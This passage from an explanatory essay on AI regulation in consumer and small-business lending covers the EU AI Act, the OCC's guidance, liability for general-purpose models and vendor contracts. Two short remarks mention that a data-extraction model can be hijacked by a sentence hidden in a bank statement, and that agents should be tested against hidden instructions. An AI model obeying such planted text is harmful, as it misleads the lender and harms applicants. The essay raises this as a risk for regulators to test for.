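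This avoids the problem with footnote 3 but creates a smaller one. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and its recitals give the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which is almost exactly what the extractor does. So a lender might argue that only its scorecard is high-risk. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and a regulator could also treat the extractor and scorecard as one system for assessing credit. The regulator seems to have the better argument, because the extractor's only purpose here is to produce the score.

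The second set of duties applies to the company that supplies the base model. Wang and colleagues quote the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform many distinct tasks. The provider of such a model must document it and give information to companies that build on it. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks.

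The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were also originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A lender should check the current text of the Act before planning around either date.

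In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework specifically for agentic AI. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, build in technical controls, and help users understand what the agent does. The lender, for example, would decide whether the agent needs to make payments at all before testing how well it makes them. The framework is easier to apply to an agent than SR 26-2 or the AI Act, but compliance is voluntary.

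### Regulating uses or technologies

Wang and colleagues argue for regulating uses, citing four differences between predictive and generative AI. The first is generality. Predictive tools for hiring, lending and tenant screening all help make decisions about people, so they raise similar questions of fairness and accountability. A general-purpose model can also write children's stories or computer code, and these uses share no risks with a credit decision. A rule covering all of them can hardly be based on anything except technical features, such as the model's size. Wang and colleagues expect such rules to be broad but shallow.

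The second difference is that tests of a base model reveal little about the harm it will do in a particular use. Wang and colleagues cite the example of California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm. The third is that generative models raise legal questions that predictive ones mostly didn't, such as whether an output infringes copyright or defames someone, and each of these areas has its own experts and legal tests. The fourth is that the supply chain is longer, which makes responsibility harder to assign.

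Regulators should generally choose what to regulate based on its use and consequences, and rely on technical proxies, such as the amount of computing power used in training, only in narrow circumstances. They should also consider the whole chain of events that leads to a harm, including physical and economic barriers outside the AI system.

The first recommendation is partly about evasion. Wang and colleagues describe Aereo, a company that streamed broadcast television by giving each viewer a tiny antenna and a separate copy of each programme. Aereo designed the service around an earlier copyright ruling, but the US Supreme Court found it functionally equivalent to a cable company. A lender that replaced its scorecard with a language model could escape SR 26-2 in a similar way, whether or not it meant to.

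The third and least familiar recommendation is that regulators should find out which practical barriers existing rules rely on, and whether AI weakens them. Wang and colleagues give the example of biological weapons, where AI may make knowledge easier to get but people would still need materials and laboratories. A milder example from lending is that a careless clerk can send only so many wrong letters in a day, which may have given supervisors time to notice. An agent removes that barrier, but lenders can add a new one by setting a daily limit in the payment software.

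There is also a good case for rules about particular technologies. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an authority can check a computing threshold without studying every use of a model, and that companies know in advance whether a rule applies to them. Such rules can also prevent harm instead of punishing it afterwards, for example by requiring image generators to block sexual images of real people. Wang and colleagues would accept a technical proxy if a use-based rule is impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

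Some failures in ordinary commercial systems occur in only one kind of component. Unlike a scorecard, a generative model that extracts data from bank statements can be hijacked by a sentence in one of them, and its behavior can change when the provider retires a model. If a rule required only that credit decisions be accurate, a lender could run the extractor once on each test file, record a good result and stop checking. Accuracy would be the right goal, but the test would miss variation between runs and any changes introduced by the next update.

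Regulators can therefore set duties according to how a system is used and tests according to its technology. The lender would owe the bakery a fair decision and a true reason whichever system it used. It would show that it had met those duties by testing the scorecard's calibration, the extractor's errors on real documents, and the agent's resistance to hidden instructions. The OCC's framework is fairly close to this approach. The tests will go out of date faster than the duties, which supports keeping them in guidance that the OCC intends to update regularly. This also partly justifies footnote 3, since agencies that had written detailed tests for language models in 2024 would have had to rewrite most of them by now.

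### Who answers for a failure

Regulators and companies disagree about who should be responsible when AI in finance goes wrong. In the Cambridge survey of financial services, 38% of regulators put primary responsibility on the financial firm, a minority but still more than the 18% of industry respondents who did. The lower industry figure is unsurprising, since firms have an interest in sharing the blame.

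According to National Law Review, using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. If the lender turns the bakery down because of a false income figure, the bakery can hold it to those obligations whether the error came from a clerk, the lender's prompt or a provider's update. It is less clear whether the lender can then recover anything from the provider.

Wang and colleagues explain why liability law may be hard to apply to general-purpose models. Liability usually depends on whether a company could have foreseen the harm. The developer of a hiring tool or a scorecard knows what the customer will do with it, but the provider of a general-purpose model can't foresee most uses. Under the "component parts doctrine" in American product law, the supplier of a part is liable only if the part itself is defective, if building it into the product makes it defective, or if the supplier was substantially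 involved in the integration. This works for a brake in a car, but a model that a lender has fine-tuned is no longer a separate part, so a court may find it difficult to decide whose work caused the failure.

There are still reasons to hold providers partly responsible. They control the model and can see parts of it that no customer can, and customers depend on them heavily because there are few of them. A vendor can also be more directly involved in a decision than a supplier of parts is. In the Workday case, for example, the court found it plausible that a hiring tool played a part in employers' decisions.

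The AI Act deals with some of this by changing a company's legal role. Wang and colleagues note that a deployer becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose. A lender that repurposed a general-purpose chatbot to score sole traders for credit would probably take on a provider's duties for the resulting high-risk system. That gives applicants someone to hold responsible, but it puts heavy duties on a company that may know little about the base model.

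In the United States, banks mostly have to settle responsibility for a vendor's AI by contract. One question under the OCC's framework is whether vendor contracts cover responsibility for model errors and require notice of material changes. Another problem, according to National Law Review, is that a vendor can add AI functions to its product while the old contract stays in force. Mayer Brown advises banks to write an agent's permitted actions into the contract and to require reports of anything it does beyond them. A large bank may get such terms, but a lender with 1,000 applications a month will more likely have to accept the provider's standard terms. That lender should set its agent's permissions on the assumption that it will bear the losses.

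The agencies may soon relax their expectations here too. In 2026 they proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third-party risk, because banks had often applied it too broadly and treated it as prescriptive. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the new text would let banks accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or alternatives are limited, which is largely the case in the market for base models. Comments closed on 16 November. If the agencies adopt the proposal, a bank could accept the risk of never seeing a provider's training data, but it would still owe its customers correct decisions.

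Agents that belong to customers raise further legal questions. Suppose the bakery's owner gives a personal AI agent access to a bank account, and the agent pays the wrong supplier. Crowell & Moring write that giving an agent access doesn't by itself settle whether the customer authorised a disputed transfer. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, may cover payments from the owner's personal account, but payments from the business account need a separate legal analysis.
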